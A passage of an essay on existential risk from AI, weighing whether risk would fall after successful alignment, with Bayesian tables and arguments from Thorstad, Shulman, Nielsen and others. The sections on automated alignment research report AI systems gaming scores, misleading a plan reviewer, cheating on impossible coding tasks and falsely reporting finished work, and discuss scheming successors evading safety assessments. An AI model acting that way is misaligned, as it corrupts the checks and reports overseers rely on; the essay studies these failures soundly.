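He also compares training an AI to breeding animals. If breeders selected humans for friendliness, he thinks they would probably get friendly humans, at least up to the limits of present human behaviour. If the smartest friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, he thinks it might break down only far beyond current human abilities. The comparison is encouraging about the next several tries, but it still allows for an eventual breakdown.

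### Early results

AI systems already do some of this research. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on how a weak model can train a stronger one. The weak model stands in for humans, and the strong one for a future AI smarter than humans. A score of 0 means the strong model ended up no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it reached its full potential.

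Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23. The AIs reached 0.97 after five more days and cost about $18,000. Their best method also worked on new tasks, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. But it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training system. The AIs also tried to cheat. In the mathematics tasks, for instance, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer.

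A later experiment comes closer to an AI aligning its successor. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet had to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and power-seeking, without making any of them significantly worse. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an automated audit, against 72% for the released version of Opus, which had received its full alignment training.

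This is a success, and results like it would have to continue for the risk to fall with each generation. But the ten problems Sonnet had to fix were already identified, and it had a way to measure them. Chen and colleagues point out that an AI researcher has no measurable target if a failure is new or was too minor in earlier models for anyone to build a test for it. They also didn't check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. And Opus 4.8 was only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, so the experiment provides little evidence about large jumps in capability.

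In the main part of the same study, where Claude Opus 4.8 worked on weaker models, Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the AI reran the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, but in a few it tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its plans. None of the methods they reported came from cheating. The researchers warn that a more determined AI might tamper with the scoring or hide its cheating better.

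They also expect this kind of work to slow down. Their AIs could try hundreds of ideas because each needed about half an hour of training. Some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so each experiment will take much longer. Alignment might then keep improving, but more slowly than capabilities.

A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on automating the latter. Developers can ultimately judge capabilities by objective measures such as revenue, but they have to judge alignment by human opinion, which may be wrong. They can also recover from a failed attempt to make an AI more capable.

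### Where the chain could break

The plan resembles a proof by induction. If the first AI is aligned, and each aligned AI can align the next, then all of them will be aligned. The new AI might also be less capable than its supervisor for much of its training, which would give the supervisor time to instil good values. But unlike the steps of a proof, each step of the plan could fail. If each step had a 99% chance of working, a chain of a hundred steps would have only about a 37% chance of working all the way through.

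Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think some of the steps could fail without anyone noticing. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), they consider a plan in which each generation of AIs helps assess whether the next is scheming. They assume that the AIs doing the research are not scheming, but argue that these AIs could still produce a convincing safety assessment that was catastrophically wrong.

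Some questions are hard for anyone to judge, such as what a laboratory test of honesty implies about an AI that has the power to take over. If human judges are systematically mistaken about such questions, training AIs to satisfy the judges will favour mistakes they don't catch. AIs may also make strange errors that no human would think to look for, or rely on arguments that humans can't follow.

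Evidence from several papers is also hard to combine. Suppose ten papers all conclude that a new AI is safe, and each would have had a 50% chance of missing the problem if the AI were scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is about one in a thousand. But if they share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and an error there would make them all worthless, the chance is about 10%. Bowkis and colleagues think shared errors are especially likely when copies of the same AI, with the same training, have written all the papers.

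Later work might not expose such a mistake until someone has already deployed a misaligned AI. An aligned AI that must judge its successor therefore faces much the same problem as its makers did.

Current models are not very reliable researchers either. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that they often exaggerate what they have done and play down problems, mostly on harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task 29% of the time. These habits would matter much more in an AI checking its successor, because a missed problem might affect every later generation. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* adds that early successes could make people complacent just as the stakes rise.

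Misalignment could also build up gradually. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found that some small models became less safe over repeated rounds of training on their own outputs, even when the feedback was harmless. Starting with safe behaviour therefore isn't always enough to preserve it, though the finding doesn't show that more capable AIs would make the same mistake when training their successors.

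It is also not enough to show that the first AI can improve others safely. If it changes how it makes improvements, people will have to check the new method too, as *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out. Researchers have studied mathematically how an agent could justify trusting a successor it can't fully simulate. They have some results for idealised agents, but nobody knows how well the guarantees would hold over a long series of changes to real systems.

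Competition could spoil the process even if every step were technically possible. In the evolutionary model from *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), being aligned puts AIs at a disadvantage. If alignment never brings enough benefit to make up for this, the least aligned type present eventually dominates. To prevent this, humans have to keep offering benefits that favour aligned AIs. So a good method for aligning successors might not be enough if AIs that skipped it could spread faster.

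None of these problems shows that the risk will rise from one try to the next. AIs might find ways to check alignment research that humans have missed, and they could spend far more time on it. But an aligned AI may fail to make the next one safer even if it wants to.

### Survival as evidence

Surviving a critical try could also lower people's estimate of the risk without making anything safer. A reader made a similar point in reply to Thorstad's online post about the time of perils. If humanity survives another 79 centuries, the risk was probably below 10% per century all along, because surviving that long at 10% would take a lot of luck.

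The reader compared this to basketball. If forecasters expect a team to win 30% of its games and it wins more than half, the team is probably better than they thought. A model that treats every game as independent leaves this possibility out. In one season, such a model would have given three of the 30 NBA teams less than a one in a thousand chance of winning as many games as they did.

The same reasoning applies to critical tries. Suppose alignment is either easy, with a 1% risk on each try, or hard, with a 50% risk. Someone who thinks the two are equally likely should put the risk of the first try at 25.5%.

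If we start with 100 easy worlds and 100 hard ones, 99 of the easy worlds and 50 of the hard ones survive the first try. About a third of the surviving worlds are hard, so the estimated risk of the next try falls to 17%. The table continues this calculation and shows the same one for someone who starts out 99% sure that alignment is hard.

| Successes so far | Risk of the next try, starting from even odds | Risk of the next try, starting 99% sure it is hard |
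|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.5% | 49.5% |
| 1 | 17% | 49% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 38% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 5.7% |

If every try had an independent 25.5% risk, humanity would have about a 5% chance of surviving ten. For the person who starts from even odds, the chance is about 45%, because there is a 50% chance that the world is easy, and humanity would probably survive all ten tries in an easy world.

Surviving earlier tries doesn't change the actual danger, though. People who have survived five tries have good reason to think that they don't live in a hard world, but if they do, the sixth try is exactly as dangerous as the first.

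The value of prevention is also easy to exaggerate in this example. Suppose the tries continue forever and we cut the risk of the first one by a tenth. In a hard world, this adds five percentage points to the chance of surviving it, and survivors can expect one more success before disaster. Counting the first success, the gain is 0.05 × 2, or a tenth of a successful try. In an easy world, the cut adds only a tenth of a percentage point, but survivors can expect 99 more successes, so the gain is 0.001 × 100, which is the same.

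Multiplying the average cut in risk by the average length of the future gives 1.3 successful tries, which is thirteen times the correct number. Another of Thorstad's readers described this mistake as combining the danger in worlds that are always vulnerable with the long future of worlds that were never vulnerable.

Survival is also weaker evidence if the later systems are very different from the earlier ones. The example assumes that alignment is equally hard every time, but people might find it easy to align an AI slightly smarter than they are and hard to align one that is vastly smarter.

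How people survived matters too. If developers understood why the system was aligned and had correctly predicted how it would behave, they would have much better reason for confidence than the table suggests. If they discovered that they had avoided disaster only because of a lucky mistake in training, they should probably become more worried.

The last column of the table shows why survival should do little to reassure a confident pessimist. Someone who was 99% sure that alignment is hard should still be 98% sure after one success. Ten successes would lower their estimate of the risk from the next try to 5.7%, but beforehand they should give humanity only about a 1% chance of succeeding ten times.

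A more extreme pessimist would change their mind faster, because survival would surprise them more. If "hard" meant a 95% risk on each try, someone 99% sure of "hard" would put the risk of the next try at 94% initially, 79% after one success and 20% after two. But they would give humanity only about a 1.2% chance of surviving both tries, so the later drop in risk can't give them much hope today.

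A confident pessimist who expects the danger to pass therefore needs a reason why success itself would change the odds. If they are pessimistic mainly because nobody has yet been able to study a dangerous system, they have a reason, since a success would provide a system to study. Finding a reason is harder for a pessimist who thinks that people can't tell good alignment research from bad. They might hope that an aligned AI would do the research instead, but people would first have to recognise that the AI was aligned.

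## Whether risk would stay low after alignment succeeded

Even if people manage all this and misaligned AI stops being a threat, other existential risks would remain. On Ord's estimates, they come to around 7% this century, and if the risk stayed at that level, humanity could expect to last only about 13 more centuries. For prevention to have astronomical value, something must also keep dealing with engineered diseases, nuclear war and whatever people invent next.

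### Shulman's case for lasting safety

The EA Forum post *The discount rate is not zero* argues that nothing will keep risk low, because old threats remain, people keep inventing new ones, and dangerous technologies get cheaper until small groups can afford them. Assuming a constant risk, it calculates that humanity can expect to last another 8,200 years, which corresponds to a risk of about 1.2% per century. It argues that aligned AI probably wouldn't change this much, because criminals might steal or manipulate the AI, or it might become misaligned later.

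Carl Shulman (2022), in *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'*, replied that the risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He gave seven reasons. Wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters. Cheap sensors, barriers and sterilisation would stop diseases, including engineered ones. Countries that stayed out of a nuclear war would have the technology to survive the resulting nuclear winter. Communities that could make most things locally would recover faster from any disruption, and settlements in space would survive disasters on Earth. Aligned AI would block misaligned AI and many other threats. Advanced technology would make stable policies possible, such as weapons bans enforced by AI police. Shulman expects the world to move between different situations until it reaches a stable one.

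Some of these defences could create new dangers. The obvious protection against asteroids is a way to push them off course, but *High risk, low reward* points out that leading pessimists, including Ord, oppose developing one. People would probably also use it for mining and war, and would then be more likely to send an asteroid towards the Earth than away from it. Some writers think settling space would also increase existential risk, for example by leading to military conflict.

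Settlements also help only if disasters stay local. One of Thorstad's readers objected to assuming that risk stays constant as humanity grows, since it should be harder to kill 10²⁰ people than 10¹⁰. If ten settlements each had an independent 10% chance of dying out in a century, the chance of losing all ten would be one in ten billion. But the same reader noticed that growth could also raise the risk. If a disaster that began in any one settlement would destroy them all, that chance would be 65%.

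Another commenter asked why anyone should expect aligned AI to fend off misaligned AI at least 99.9% of the time, and thought this danger alone might pose a 1–5% risk per century. Shulman answered with a version of the head-start argument. He imagined trillions of aligned AIs for every human, so a single hostile newcomer would be vastly outnumbered. If all military equipment were trustworthy, the same AIs could also prevent terrorism. Rival states could sign treaties giving up their worst weapons, and AIs they had jointly built or inspected would enforce the treaties.

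Shulman puts the remaining risk at about one in a million per century, leaving out the possibility that our world is a computer simulation that somebody might switch off. He admits that this omission is a hole in his argument, and that the possibility is a good reason not to say the future is 50 orders of magnitude more important than the present.

He thinks humanity has a better than 50% chance of reaching such a safe state. Even at exactly 50%, the expected future is half as long as it would be if safety were guaranteed. With a later risk of one in a million per century, that means half a million centuries instead of a million. Even a 1% chance would add about 10,000 centuries. To defend the figure of 8,200 years, someone would have to be far more than 99% sure that humanity will never become safe.

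Shulman cites the climate economist Martin Weitzman, who showed that people who are unsure how heavily to discount the distant future should end up close to the lowest plausible rate. *Extinction risk and longtermism* illustrates this with figures. The Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change, assumed that humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out each year. At that rate, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the estimate is at least ten times too high, and at a tenth of the rate the chance is 37%. Someone who finds the two rates equally plausible should put the chance at about 18%, which is half the chance at the lower rate and thousands of times the chance at the higher one.

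Economists have argued for years about when Weitzman's result holds for money. The result is easier to justify for extinction, because the discount factor is the probability that people survive, and averaging over the possible rates is the usual way to calculate it. The result still depends on how likely the low rate is, and Shulman's list doesn't establish a 50% chance of lasting safety.

### Arrangements that could last

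Cotton-Barratt made a more general argument in his exchange with titotal. If no way of organising an advanced society keeps risk very low, humanity is very unlikely to have a vast future. If there is such a way, people will probably put a lot of effort into finding it, even if nobody can describe it now. A sceptic therefore has to argue that no such arrangement exists, or that humanity has almost no chance of reaching it.

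titotal asked why the risk couldn't settle at something like 1%. Cotton-Barratt agreed that it might, and that the future would then not be very large. But he thought it was enough for humanity to have some chance of reaching a safer arrangement.

He finds it hard to believe that no such arrangement exists, partly because error-correcting codes let people store information reliably on unreliable equipment. Suppose each copy of a message has a 1% chance of containing an error in a particular place. With three copies and a majority vote, the chance of a wrong result falls to about 0.03%, and with seven copies it falls to about one in three million. A system can therefore be far more reliable than any of its parts. But this works only if the errors are independent, and someone who deliberately corrupted four of the seven copies would defeat it.

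Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that AI could make institutions last in a similar way. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to preserve detailed statements of a wide variety of values without loss. People could then build AGI-based institutions that would probably pursue those values competently for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

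MacAskill explains how this might work in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of his paper *Persistent Path-Dependence*. People would write a constitution, align an AGI with the goal of enforcing it, and give the AGI the power to do so. They would store copies of its neural weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in several places so that no single accident could destroy every copy. The AGIs doing the daily work might change as they learned, so people would periodically reload the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to settle what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

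MacAskill also thinks some of the usual causes of change may disappear. Rulers die and their successors want different things, but digital minds need not age. New inventions upset old arrangements, but people may eventually have invented all the major technologies. And if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever holds them could keep them indefinitely. He isn't very confident that any of this will happen, but he thinks it likely enough to be worth preparing for.

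The end of invention matters most for existential risk. Thorstad worries that future technologies will be more dangerous than present ones, but if there are only so many to discover, new dangers will eventually stop appearing. People would still need defences against all the existing dangers at once, but they would no longer have to prepare for surprises.

But an arrangement can last without being good or safe. Perfect copying also preserves mistakes. If a constitution's drafters overlooked some danger, every copy of the AGI might overlook it too. One of MacAskill's readers asked what would happen if several such institutions had conflicting values. They might fight until one wiped out the others, and nobody could call that outcome stable in advance. Worse, the methods that could preserve a peaceful federation could also preserve a dictatorship.

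### Dangers that aligned AI leaves behind

Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that people worry too much about whether AI will escape human control. He thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligent AI will give to whoever or whatever uses it. He doesn't think alignment would make the world safe, even in the broad sense he often uses, which includes training an AI to refuse dangerous requests.

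Nielsen starts from the fact that the same knowledge can help and harm. Quantum mechanics led to modern electronics and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons. An AI that understood nature far better than we do would probably make more discoveries of both kinds. Some might be what he calls "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies that could end humanity. Nobody knows of one yet, but his candidates include engineered viruses and mirror bacteria. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise.

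Some people would use such a recipe if they had it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific expertise, and some of its leaders were trying to bring about the apocalypse. Police found that it had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed dozens. Nielsen fears that AI would give groups like this the competence they have so far lacked.

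An aligned AI could refuse to help people who want to cause harm, but they could look for another one. Armed forces and some open-source developers will want systems with fewer restrictions, and safeguards are often easy to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain an open-source model to give much more help to someone trying to start a pandemic. Nielsen concludes that alignment is unstable, because anyone who can build a restricted system can build an unrestricted one more easily.

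If he is right, keeping risk very low would be extremely difficult. Suppose a million people could each use a recipe for ruin. The total risk would stay at 0.01% per century only if each person had less than a one in ten billion chance of using it in that time.

War could also continue between countries whose AI systems all did exactly as they were told. Nielsen expects several parties with conflicting aims to build superintelligent AI, unless one organisation becomes totalitarian and stops the rest. A commenter on *The discount rate is not zero* adds that the danger grows with the number of rivals. Twenty nuclear rivals form 190 pairs, compared with one pair when there are only two rivals. If each pair had a 0.1% chance per century of starting a war that ended humanity, the total risk per century would be about 17% with twenty rivals, up from 0.1% with two.

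Shulman's sensors, AI police and treaties are meant to address these dangers. Nielsen thinks the best reply to his worries is that people would find other ways to stay safe, such as controlling the equipment for making viruses, and would have superintelligent AI to help. He grants that people have dealt with the early problems of thousands of inventions in this way. But he doubts that institutions will keep up if AI discovers in a few years what might otherwise take centuries, and he notes that defence may be harder than attack.

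The worry about speed is a reason to expect danger for a while after alignment succeeds, but not a reason to expect it forever, since institutions could eventually catch up. The worry about attack and defence is more serious for long-term risk, because if there is a recipe for ruin that no defence can stop, the risk will stay high unless somebody can reliably keep people from using it.

That would take very thorough policing, which creates a danger of its own. A force of AIs able to stop every terrorist on Earth would be just as useful to someone who wanted to seize power and keep it. Shulman proposes that rival states build and inspect the AIs together, so that none of them could use the force against the others. This seems to me the most attractive arrangement, but the states would have to agree to it before one of them felt strong enough to do without it. Nielsen thinks almost none of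 the necessary forms of government exist today. He adds that people in 5,000 BCE would probably have expected disaster if they had known how much destructive power their descendants would have, but that law and democracy have since helped a lot.

### Would a lasting fall in risk be surprising?

People who believe in a time of perils predict that existential risk, which was moderate for a while but has recently risen and is still growing, will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there forever. Thorstad thinks this is a very unusual prediction. Few quantities in nature behave this way. Without a specific argument for it, he would give it a probability below one in a million, and perhaps below one in a billion.

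A commenter on his post replied that the alternatives are strange too. Existential risk might always have been low, but pessimists reject this because of the evidence that it is high now. If it had always been high, humanity would have needed extraordinary luck to last this long. Otherwise, risk has risen and will either stay high until people die out or fall again. The commenter saw no reason at the outset to think it much more likely to stay high than to fall, and would want strong arguments before putting the chance of a fall below 10%.

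The commenter also looked at how individuals face death. A gunshot victim either dies or recovers, and the danger from most infections passes in the same way. Hardly anyone spends a long time repeatedly facing a one in four chance of death, and the commenter thought that not even kamikaze pilots did. But the commenter admitted that the comparison also weakens the optimist's case, because people who recover rarely become much safer than they were before.

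That may still be safe enough to matter. Ord's estimate of natural risk, one in ten thousand per century, is a reasonable guess at how safe humanity was before it invented dangerous technologies. If risk returned to that level, preventing a catastrophe would be worth hundreds of centuries in the earlier example with one critical try. Shulman's figure of one in a million is a hundred times lower, so the comparison with gunshots and infections gives his figure little support.

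Another commenter defended Thorstad, arguing that Thorstad's claim is about a short dangerous period followed by very low risk. Risk could instead fall slowly, or not very far. So even if some kind of fall were as likely as no fall, the kind the pessimist needs could be much less than a tenth as likely as the alternatives. Many simple patterns also favour continued danger. If risk is on a rising trend, it will keep rising. If it swings up and down, high risk will keep returning. If big changes are rare, the present level will probably last.

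The first commenter admitted overlooking the swings, and accepted that someone might reasonably start out 90% to 99.9% sure that risk won't fall in the way the pessimist needs. That would leave a chance of between one in ten and one in a thousand that it will, far above one in a million. The defender of Thorstad didn't think the exercise was very valuable, because technology causes most of the risk and we can learn little from general patterns unless we also think carefully about the technologies.

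I think that is right, and it makes Thorstad's request for a positive argument more important than his very low starting probabilities. Shulman at least begins such an argument by listing the technologies and describing what they would do, though he doesn't show that people would build all of them in time or use them well.

### Flare-ups and small chances

Thorstad also points out that risk might fall and then rise again. Suppose it drops from 20% to 0.002% per century. If it stays there, humanity can expect about 50,000 more centuries. But if one century in a hundred, at random, is as dangerous as the present one, humanity can expect only about 500. These dangerous centuries would remain the main source of risk unless they came less than once every 10,000 centuries.

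The flare-ups might also get weaker, and one commenter noted that if each was much less dangerous than the last, humanity could still have some chance of surviving them all. But Thorstad sees no reason to expect today's dangerous technologies or reckless leaders to be the last. He says that without relying on stories about superintelligent AI, a permanent fall in risk is harder to defend than a temporary one. *AGI and lock-in* would help the pessimist most here. Ordinary institutions seldom last even a thousand years, but an AI that could enforce the same rules for millions of years might prevent the flare-ups as well.

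How much the chance of lasting safety matters depends on how small that chance is. The table uses the earlier case in which people cut a 20% risk from a single critical try by a tenth. It assumes that success either lowers the later risk to Shulman's one in a million per century or leaves it at 20%.

| Chance that a success brings lasting safety | Value of the cut, in present centuries |
|---|---|
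| 50% | 10,000 |
| 10% | 2,000 |
| 1% | 200 |
| 0.1% | 20 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1 |

Someone who puts the chance of lasting safety at 1% would value prevention much less than Shulman does, but would still have a strong case for it. At one in a million, lasting safety adds only a fiftieth of a century in expectation, and the rest of the value comes from the few centuries humanity could expect anyway. Thorstad accepts that even this chance could give prevention astronomical value on many assumptions. For instance, if a safe future also held a million times as many people in each century, that fiftieth of a century would be worth 20,000 centuries.

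Thorstad replies that a small chance of lasting safety, combined with other doubts, can greatly weaken the case for helping the distant future. He imagines someone who thinks the best ways of helping the distant future are 10¹⁵ times better than the best ways of helping people now. If they give lasting safety a one in 100,000 chance, the advantage falls to 10¹⁰. It falls further if they aren't sure that morality requires them to maximise expected value. Thorstad thinks doubts about the time of perils alone might reduce the advantage by a factor of between 10³ and 10¹⁰. He prefers combining several doubts to looking for a single objection strong enough to eliminate the advantage.

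One reader thought that a one in 100,000 chance that risk would stay low was badly miscalibrated, and offered Thorstad a bet at 2,000 to 1 that within ten years he would put the chance above 50%. Another doubted that such a change would prove much, since people also change their minds for cultural reasons. At Shulman's 50%, the loss Thorstad describes is only a factor of two, so its size depends almost entirely on how seriously one takes the reasons for expecting safety.

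Thorstad also questions whether the future would be good. The calculations so far count every safe century as a gain, but that is wrong if the arrangement that keeps people alive also makes them miserable. A dictatorship that reduced the risk of extinction to one in a million per century could have an expected lifespan of a hundred million years. If life under it were worse than no life at all, its stability would make the outcome worse.
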